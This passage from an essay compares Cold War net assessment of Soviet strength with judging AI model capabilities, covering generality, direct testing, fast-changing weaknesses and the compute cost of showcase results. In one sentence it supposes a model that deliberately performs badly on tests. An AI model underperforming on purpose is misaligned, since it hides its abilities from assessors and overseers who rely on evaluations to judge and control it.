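Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that net assessment was ill-defined and that civilians should not be assessing military matters. Skypek adds that much of the necessary data was imprecise or out of date, and that the armed services didn't always want to hand over evidence of their weaknesses. There is also no scorecard comparing Marshall's judgments with ordinary intelligence estimates. The case for net assessment rests mainly on the questions its analysts asked, especially whether a rival's strength would meet a weakness on one's own side.

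### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Soviet Union was a collection of organisations, and different people designed its rockets and made its tyres. An engineer whom the planners sent to a missile factory could not also build tractors, whereas training that improves a general-purpose AI model at one task can also improve it at others. An outstanding achievement is therefore better evidence of wider ability in a general-purpose model than it was in the Soviet Union. The comparison is closer when a company builds a specialised system or spends most of its training effort on mathematics and code.

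Assessors can also test a model directly, whereas CIA analysts had to infer the quality of a factory from photographs, journals and the occasional defector. A hospital can test whether a model can summarise its records by giving it 500 old ones. This removes the best excuse for relying on a showcase. But outsiders can't test a model that a company doesn't let them use, and METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks even for a model it could use. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would be more like a closed state, because assessors would have to look for indirect signs of what it could do.

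Soviet weaknesses changed slowly. The civilian computer industry lagged in the 1960s and was still behind in the 1980s, so a careful study stayed useful for years. AI models have overcome some glaring weaknesses within months, so a detailed profile of their abilities may be out of date before a government finishes discussing it.

The other large difference is that AI models can be copied. The Soviet Union had to build each missile, but a company with a model that can do a task can run thousands of copies, limited mainly by computing power. For AI, the dispute over the military burden is a better parallel than the missile gap, because it was about what a visible success had cost. American analysts could see a Soviet warship for years before they learned its price in rubles. A buyer impressed by a model's famous proof should likewise find out how much computing it took before assuming the model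 will solve the buyer's own problem for the price of a subscription.
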